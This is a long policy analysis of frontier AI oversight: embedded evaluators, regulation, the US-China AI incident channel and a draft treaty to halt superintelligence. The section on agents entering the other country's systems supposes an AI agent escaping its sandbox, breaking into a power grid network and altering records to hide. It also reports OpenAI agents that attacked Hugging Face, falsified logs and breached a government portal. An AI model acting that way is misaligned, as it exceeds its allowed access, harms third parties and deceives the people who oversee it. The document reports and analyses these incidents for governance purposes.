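Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They plan to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so.

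Several safety researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

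The restrictions on talking to staff are probably the most serious, because an employee can point out what the company failed to test, and an evaluator reading documents sees only what the company chose to write down. An employee who must first get onto a list may also decide to keep quiet.

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he fears the company is backing away from it. If so, the accord may have done some harm by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet. But the accord also gave the companies a reason to hire an outside evaluator by a fixed date.

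### Who pays the evaluators, and who has to listen

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who can criticise but not give orders. But bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential, while METR can publish, so it is better placed to tell rivals what it has seen. Even real supervisors sometimes fail, as the Federal Reserve did when it found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before the bank's 2023 collapse but did not push it hard enough to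 fix them.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It is fair to disclose this connection, but the article gives no example of METR going easy on Anthropic. METR's finding that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed alarmed many people outside the company, which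 suggests that METR is not going easy on it.

The same article says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The contract is small next to Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion, but it matters a lot to the team that holds it and would like to renew it. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them, and many top-rated securities failed. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

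A levy on all developers could pay for the evaluators, and a public agency could assign them to companies, so no evaluator would lose a contract for being strict. But a voluntary scheme can't ensure that developers pay the levy and accept the evaluators assigned to them.

The present arrangements would also do little to verify an agreement on pacing. No task announced so far includes confirming that a company has delayed a training run. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's research speed. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help it judge them by the same standard, but its team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

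### Government testing institutes

Governments have their own testers, whom the companies neither choose nor pay. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private testers, and that outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) lists what a government can add: classified intelligence, secure computers, and experts in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A private evaluator can't easily judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

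However, these institutes began by testing models that companies chose to give them. A company that expects a bad result could hand over its model late or not at all.

The institutes have formed an international network, which first met in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In an early joint exercise, several members tested the same model and found that small differences in method changed the results. This makes a shared limit on capability harder to set, but the network is a sensible place to work out common tests.

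### How a law changes the payoffs

A law applies to companies that would never sign a promise or invite an evaluator. It also protects a careful company from falling behind, because its rivals must take the same precautions.

Suppose a law fines companies F points for racing, inspectors catch a share q of offenders, and the payoffs are those Axelrod used for the prisoner's dilemma. Against a careful rival, racing is then worth 5 − qF on average, down from 5, while restraint is worth 3. Against a racing rival, racing is worth 1 − qF and restraint is worth 0. Restraint is therefore better whatever the rival does if qF is greater than 2. If inspectors catch every offender, a fine just above 2 is enough, but if they catch one in four, the fine has to be above 8. A penalty therefore deters little if nobody notices the offence, and evaluators have little power without a penalty.

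Even a huge fine may not deter a company that expects to gain a permanent advantage by winning the race. A government would then need the power to stop the company before it wins. Amodei wants American regulators to have this power, and he compares AI to aircraft and medicines, where one careless company can endanger the public.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei would apply his principles only to frontier companies. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set them out in detail:

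- Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use one internally, as well as before release. It also reports serious incidents.
- Testing and audits. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
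- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to let them in.
- A speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
- Pacing. Regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no specific levels.

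The last principle comes closest to an agreement to slow down but is also the vaguest. Its effect depends largely on where an agency sets the levels and what it accepts as a matching improvement.

Critics of Anthropic say Amodei's proposals also go further than some of the company's lobbying. Diario TI cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight. It also mentions an Anthropic draft bill that surfaced in October and would have overridden state laws, although Amodei now opposes overriding them. The text of any bill that Anthropic supports next year will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

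### How much a waiting period would slow research

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait should give people time to study a new model and keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly.

Suppose developing the next model takes 180 days with the help of the old model, and the new one would make the work s times as fast. A company that waits D days before using the new model does D days of work at the old speed and the rest at the new speed, so development takes D + (180 − D)/s days.

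| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 3 times | 60 days | 69 days | 120 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait delays development by only 30 days if the new model makes research 50% faster, because the company keeps working with the old model in the meantime. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, development takes more than five times as long as it would without the wait. No matter how good the new model is, the next one can't be ready in less than 90 days. The rule would therefore slow companies only a little now, but much more if AI takes over most of the research.

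A company could get round the wait in several ways. It could improve its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable". It could also label some of its research as safety work, since better methods for controlling a model's behaviour often make the model more useful. Without evaluators inside the company, it could ignore the wait unnoticed.

### Laws already on the books

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for developers of the most capable models:

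| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and report on risks before release | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect models from theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
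| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has also enacted SB 315. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) lists it, along with the California and New York laws, as a transparency measure that Anthropic backed.

The laws in the table cover much of Amodei's first principle. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, which is part of the second principle. None of the three laws requires embedded evaluators or makes a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

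These laws would affect a race differently because their fines differ in size. California's law applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and for such a company a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. That would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a month on its rivals. The European fine of 3 per cent of turnover is harder to ignore. Legislation can also bind unwilling companies. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the European Act, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

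Mowshowitz illustrates another weakness of disclosure laws with Anthropic, which wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He expects that companies could game a required risk report if they wanted to, and he doubts that required tests and audits would have much effect unless somebody can act on the results.

Congress could strengthen or eliminate these laws, and in June 2026 it had several proposals to consider. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint in the same week as an executive order on AI and a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The White House also has a framework, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted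 it without adding strong federal duties, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Small developers, open models and companies abroad

Complying with a law takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If risk reports, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion spends 0.02 per cent. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt smaller companies by covering only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing could still be covered, which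 is hard to avoid if its models are as dangerous as those of an established company.

The American Conservative makes a subtler objection to openness between rivals. It compares Amodei's plan to nineteenth-century American railway cartels, whose members lobbied for published rates because secret discounts had been undermining their agreements. Publishing the rates made cheating easy to detect. Embedded evaluators could likewise help AI companies police an agreement, whether it made AI safer or only spared them the expense of competing. Evaluators could limit this danger by publishing their safety findings and keeping prices, costs and product plans confidential.

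Almost all of these schemes work poorly for open models. An evaluator can watch how a developer uses its own model, but not what thousands of strangers do with copies of it. A regulator can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a waiting period can't stop those people from using it to build another. The government would have to act before release, and strict rules at that stage might end the publication of the most capable open models. That would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on these models, and anyone who wants an alternative to the largest developers.

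Foreign companies are the hardest to regulate. The European Union applies its rules to any model on its market, wherever the developer trained it, and American legislators could do the same. A foreign company would then have a reason to comply if it wanted American customers, but not if it used its best model only at home to build a better one. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, such a company would need 18 days for work that takes an American competitor 99. Amodei would therefore combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures might keep Chinese developers behind for a while but would not make them more careful.

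## The dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China

Only the Chinese government can restrain Chinese developers that do not depend on American customers. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither agreed to slow its AI development.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

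Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to make the same promise. Neither government was known to want a machine making that choice, so the promise required them to give up little. It was still useful because each now had the other's public commitment.

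Talks resumed under President Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as Gong reports in *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the next summit, economic officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News).

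Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up the dialogue and a separate channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

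On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials, gave a speech in New York on relations with China. He said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

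Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting produced little in writing about AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

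Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The tariff truce expires on 10 January (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), so trade may leave little time for AI.

### Two versions of the same agreement

The American account comes from a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, and from an interview Bessent gave after the Shenzhen meeting. China's account comes from its foreign ministry.

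| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Human control, at Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always be under human control |

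The US and Chinese versions of the September agreement match in substance. Both describe a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. AI is seventh on the Chinese list of eight results.

The disagreement over the name could matter in an emergency. The Chinese ministry declined to contradict Trump, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own documents. Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a Chinese official warned of a "super intelligence incident" would need to know whether an ordinary AI agent had escaped human control or something far more capable than people had.

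Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has argued that the two countries need shared terms for AI risks. Defining these terms would not require either side to give up any capability. Without them, each side could interpret a rule to report a "serious" incident or a "loss of control" however it wanted.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen trip, but he described it in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first description would cover a missile defence system that has to fire within seconds, but the second might not.

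China has not confirmed either one in its reports of the meeting. In the official account on the website of the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports the same remark and does not mention military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed on more in private. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower but firmer, because both governments published it.

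Competition between the two countries would probably affect the military understanding, although Bessent said it would not. A force that waits for a person to approve each shot is slower than one that doesn't, so in a war each side would be tempted to drop the requirement for approval, whatever the other did. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because an officer who approves fifty targets a minute still counts as "involved". The nuclear promise is easier to keep, because a country whose weapons would survive a first strike loses little by taking a few more minutes to decide, and a mistake would be a disaster for both countries.

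### When an agent enters the other country's systems

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment, gets into the network of a Chinese power company and alters records there to hide what it did. Neither the American company nor the US government knows yet.

Chinese investigators find an intruder that works around the clock, operates from an American data centre and covers its tracks. Given what they know, they would reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency of preparing to cut off the electricity in a war. They might then break into American systems to find out more or to prepare an attack of their own. American officials unaware of the test would, just as reasonably, see an unprovoked Chinese intrusion.

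Parts of this scenario have already happened. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had less reason to suspect an attack than China would.

A warning helps only if China believes it. Suppose that before hearing anything, Chinese analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is an accident. Suppose also that Washington would warn them after 90 per cent of real accidents. How far a warning changes their minds then depends on how often they think Washington would pass off a deliberate operation as an accident:

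| Share of operations that Washington would call accidents | Chance of an accident, after a warning | Chance of an accident, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |

For the middle row, the chance after a warning is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 0.69.

Which row applies depends partly on when the warning arrives. Spies who warn their victim lose their access, so a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion is credible evidence that it was accidental. Once the victim has found the intruder, a spy could just as easily call the intrusion an accident, so few people would believe the claim.

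The last column shows a drawback of having a channel. Without one, China's analysts learn nothing from silence and stay at 20 per cent. But if Washington normally uses a channel, its silence makes an accident look like an attack. The channel could therefore make matters worse if the American company is slow to tell its government.

### What the channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. American law is poorly suited to this. California's law gives companies 15 days to report and New York's gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines are far too long for a warning meant to arrive before the victim finds the intruder, and the reports go to state officials. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators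 to report larger incidents within four hours, but they were written with the victims of intrusions in mind.

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it needed about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, would call for a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

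A low threshold for reporting incidents gives officials regular practice, but it could cause them to miss an urgent warning among trivial ones. If the threshold is high, officials who have never dealt with each other may exchange their first message only after the damage is done. The governments could combine the two by reporting every agent that is still active in the other country, and reporting those already stopped only if they caused serious harm.

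Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government will announce its own attack, so for deliberate attacks the channel would mostly be useful when the attackers are criminals or terrorists. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects the command of nuclear weapons.

The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo expects that job to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The two countries have a poor record of keeping such contacts open. They signed an agreement in 1998 to prevent accidents between their forces at sea and in the air, but the meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda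 for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had refused a call between the two defence ministers. Suspending contact is an easy way to show anger, and an AI channel would be an obvious one to suspend.

Good relations between the current leaders are a weak safeguard. In a speech summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders have met more often this year than American and Chinese leaders had in any previous year. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. But their successors may not feel bound by the relationship, as Axelrod noted of politicians in general. Technical staff who know their counterparts might stay in their posts after both leaders have left.

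### What each side would keep secret

Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Some of the most useful details would give away very little:

| What the warning could contain | How it would help the victim | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target and network addresses | Find and block the agent | Very little |
| How the agent got in | Close the gap | A software flaw that spies may want to use |
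| What the agent is able to do | Judge the danger | How advanced the developer is |
| The model's weights or training methods | Hardly at all | Much of the developer's lead |

The victim has secrets too. By confirming where it saw the agent, it would show which parts of its networks it watches.

A government may be tempted to stay silent about an accident because admitting it is embarrassing. Suppose the victim retaliates 30 per cent of the time if it finds the agent without warning, and 10 per cent of the time if warned. If the victim is certain to find the agent, a warning cuts the risk of retaliation by two-thirds. But if the victim has less than a one in three chance of finding it, staying silent is less risky, even before counting the embarrassment. Governments therefore have the least reason to report the intrusions that are hardest to find, unless they expect the victim to discover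 the concealment later and trust them less.

Most details of the channel are still undecided. After the September summit, the Greek magazine InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. The White House also had not named the government bodies that would run it, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The two governments have not explained whether the channel covers military systems, or who must give the warning when someone in a third country misuses an open model that a Chinese or American company released.

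### Safety research that rivals can share

The dialogue is supposed to cover testing methods as well as incidents, which raises an old worry that sharing safety methods will also reveal other things to a rival. In the 1960s the United States openly described the idea behind the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. In the early 1990s it decided not to share the technology with China. Sanger and Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration feared sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons.

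*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses each area of research by whether working on it together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. It concludes that verification research and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) look suitable for cooperation.

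Verification and incident reporting are well suited to cooperation between the United States and China. A method for proving that a data centre is not training a forbidden model does not help anyone train a better one. Both countries also have to understand a verification method before they will trust its results, so they benefit from developing it together. The same is true of a procedure for reporting an escaped agent, which works only if both follow it.

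The exchange on testing that Bessent described could be harder to do safely. General advice, such as testing a model before using it internally, reveals nothing sensitive. But a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains expert knowledge of which steps are difficult, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Research on making models follow instructions reliably is also awkward to share because it tends to make the models more useful.

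Bucknall and colleagues' paper analyzes risks by drawing on past cooperation over strategic technologies, and does not test what happens when rivals share this research. A government that distrusts its rival may still object to joint work on verification, for fear that the visiting researchers will learn about more than verification. But the paper answers the broad claim that any cooperation on AI safety helps China catch up, by arguing that how much it helps depends on the topic.

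### How little the agreement limits

The arrangement is partial cooperation, in which rivals agree on some risks but compete over everything else. Each side can still build models of any size, as fast as it likes. If the channel works, it makes an accident less likely to start a conflict, but it doesn't reduce the chance of an accident. It might even encourage slightly more haste if leaders come to think that a phone call can contain the consequences.

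An agreement to report incidents is also relatively easy to keep. A government that fails to report an escaped AI agent avoids embarrassment but gains no lead in AI, whereas a company that breaks a promise to slow down gains on its rivals. The channel can therefore begin without data centre inspections.

In his September essay, Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause in AI development. The incident channel requires less than any of these because it forbids nothing. The dialogue may come closer to the lowest level. Bessent has suggested it could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, and both would suffer if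 terrorists obtained them, so neither would give up much by agreeing to keep AI from helping to make them. But secret state biological weapons programmes would remain as hard to detect as the Soviet one was.

A full pause would require both governments to give up something they value and to trust that a rival was not secretly continuing. A limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, which Amodei has compared to SALT, would be less drastic but raise the same difficulty.

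Small agreements sometimes come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and finished negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty a few weeks later. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, however, so the hotline may not have helped bring about the treaty. An AI channel could contribute more directly to a larger agreement if it gave officials a record of what the other side had reported and whether those reports proved true.

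### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump accepts that AI has harmful elements that need careful management, but at Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could control or stifle it. In September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view in June. Bessent has since called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

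China is more willing to talk about international rules, although it too rejected Amodei's call to slow down. It wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. That would probably suit China better than rules written by Washington and a few companies, because most UN members are neither American allies nor leading AI developers. In the September talks, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

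The two countries disagree over who should be ahead. Their leaders agreed in September to base the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The US government openly seeks an advantage in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

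Some Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. When news of the planned dialogue broke in July, they argued that Washington wanted to talk only because it feared losing the race, and would tighten its restrictions anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). The agenda was due to include intellectual property protection as well as the risks of frontier AI, which probably strengthened their suspicion.

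American sceptics worry that cooperation would give away their country's lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, however, call the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

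Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Specialists who spoke to VOA before Shenzhen thought that a first exchange about recent incidents would show that both governments were serious. OpenAI's accidents last summer would be a good place to start, since much about them is already public and the United States would lose very little by describing them to Chinese officials.

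## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the means of checking it

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would go much further than the incident channel between the United States and China. The institute is an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

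The drafters do not expect governments to sign the treaty soon, and they describe many of its numbers as guesses. But because the text contains numbers and deadlines, readers can work out what a halt would require and where it might fail.

### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would join the treaty first, because they lead in AI and could bring in most other countries. The drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The drafters therefore consider a global agreement necessary.

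Aaron Scher, one of the four, had earlier been less certain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that the American government might be able to control frontier AI through domestic law for a while, if export controls and tight security kept other countries far enough behind.

Under the draft, the two countries form an Executive Council that other powerful states may later join, and every member has a veto. The Council appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and oversees training. In an emergency, the head can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council confirms it.

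The Council can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A country such as Britain or India would be agreeing to future rules it could not block, unless it obtained a seat. The drafters want a small Council so that it can act quickly, and they expect strong states to bargain for seats. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. The drafters suggest it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

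### What the draft forbids

Members promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. It counts chips in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

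| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² calculations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical AI and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

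Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen of these chips running continuously would reach the lower training limit in about a week and the upper one in two years.

The upper limit is strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit in computing power to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The treaty would let people keep using those models but would ban training new general-purpose models on that scale.

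Because AI can keep improving even under a cap on computing power, the draft also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training that is spread across many small sites that inspectors might miss. If the Technical Body classes a topic as prohibited, members may not fund, teach or publish work on it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

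### Violators, outsiders and members who leave

If a member breaks the rules, the Council can impose extra monitoring, take away its AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

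This might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine it working between the United States and China. If China bombed an American data centre, a promise signed years earlier would give the United States little reason not to respond. The Council could not formally find either country in breach without that country's consent, since each has a veto. Each would therefore rely mainly on the other's fear of a renewed race, much as the superpowers did under the 1963 test ban.

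Countries outside the treaty would barely be able to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. These limits would give them a reason to join, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did.

A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that leaves in order to build superintelligence would not want to comply. The drafters acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, but do not include it in the treaty.

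### Finding the chips

Verification starts with counting chips, because inspectors can't check what a chip is doing if they don't know it exists. New chips are easier to count than existing ones because a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, although China's growing chip industry would add more factories to watch.

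Owners of chips already in use would have to report them, and officials would check the reports against sales records and visit suspicious buildings. The drafters expect officials to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. They allow two years for the rest. But the treaty text gives members only 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16, so even an honest government could be in breach for most of those two years.

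Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines and the heat. A thousand need only 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might use. Scher and Thiergart therefore trust chip tracking more than searches for secret data centres. But tracking will miss chips that have already disappeared from the records, and the drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

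### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and watch them with cameras, but they also need to know what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could help, in which the data centre keeps a register of its work. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then add up the chip-hours that the confirmed work needed and check whether the remaining chip-hours could hide a forbidden training run.

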